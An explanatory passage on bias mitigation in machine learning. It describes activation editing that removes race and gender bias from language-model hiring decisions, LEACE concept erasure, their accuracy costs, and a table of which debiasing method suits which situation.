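Retraining a model with billions of weights against an adversary is expensive, and a change made for one task may affect many others. Editing its activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, requires only some averages. Karvonen and Marks, who corrected biased hiring decisions this way, computed the average activations for inputs about Black and white people, and for men and women, from short artificial scenarios. The scaled difference between two averages gives a direction u of length 1. They then replace every activation v with

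v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. If the groups average 3 and 1, every activation ends up at 2. They do this for each word at every layer.

The directions came from artificial scenarios but also worked on real résumés, where the edit removed nearly all of an 11-point advantage for Black candidates in the model Mistral Small 24B. The loss on MMLU, the general knowledge test, varied by model:

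| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Setting the component along u to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions but did not measure whether an attacker could still read race from the activations. Their method needs access to the model's internals, so they applied it to open models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

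Belrose and colleagues take more care to erase a concept completely. They fit LEACE one layer at a time, using activations already edited at earlier layers, because each edit changes what later layers receive. When they removed parts of speech, rather than a protected attribute, the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. How much an edit harms predictions therefore depends on how much the model's task relies on the concept, and most hiring decisions should not rely on race at all.

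### Which method suits which situation

An adversary remains a sensible choice when an engineer is training the network anyway, the attribute has many values or is continuous, and the decision-maker can't use a person's group membership. Otherwise, another method is usually worth trying first.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One task, with each person's group available at decision time | Separate cut-offs for each group | Treats equal scores differently and may need random decisions |
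| One task, with group labels only for the training data | Reweighting, then an adversary or an HSIC penalty | No guarantee, and the last two need tuning |
| No group labels for the task data | An attribute predictor trained on other data | Its mistakes weaken the protection |
| No access to the weights, only to scores | Separate cut-offs | Needs each person's group |
| A frozen encoder and linear heads | LEACE for parity, TC-LEACE for equalized odds | Neural networks can still recover the attribute |
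| Many tasks or unknown users | A nonlinear eraser, tested with new attackers | A better attacker may succeed |
| A guarantee against every possible head | A decision-tree encoder with a certificate, such as FARE | Coarse representations and sometimes loose limits |
| A language model with open weights | Activation editing | Some models lose general ability |
| Decisions that need visible reasons | Word selection for text, or a readable model with adjusted cut-offs | Harmless-looking words or columns can still reveal group |
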